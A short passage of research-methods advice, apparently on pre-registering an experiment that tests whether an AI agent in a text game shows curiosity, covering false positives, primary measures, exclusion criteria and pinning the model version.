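A researcher can compute dozens of measures from a game log, and some will seem to show curiosity by chance. If the researcher tests 12 independent measures on an agent with no preferences, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The researcher should therefore choose one main measure before the experiment and report any others as secondary.

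Before the first run, the researcher should also write down how large a fall in the archive reading rate would count as evidence of habit. Otherwise, if the rate falls, someone who believes the agent is curious can say that office manners held it back, while a sceptic can say that it was only following adventure-game habits, and both explanations will sound reasonable.

The plan should also state the exact prompts, the number of runs and the criteria for excluding a run, such as failure to deliver the parcel. Trial runs can help check the wording and estimate the intra-run correlation, but the final analysis should leave out their results because the researcher will have adjusted the game after seeing them. The plan should name the exact version of the model, since the company may update it between the trial runs and the main experiment.
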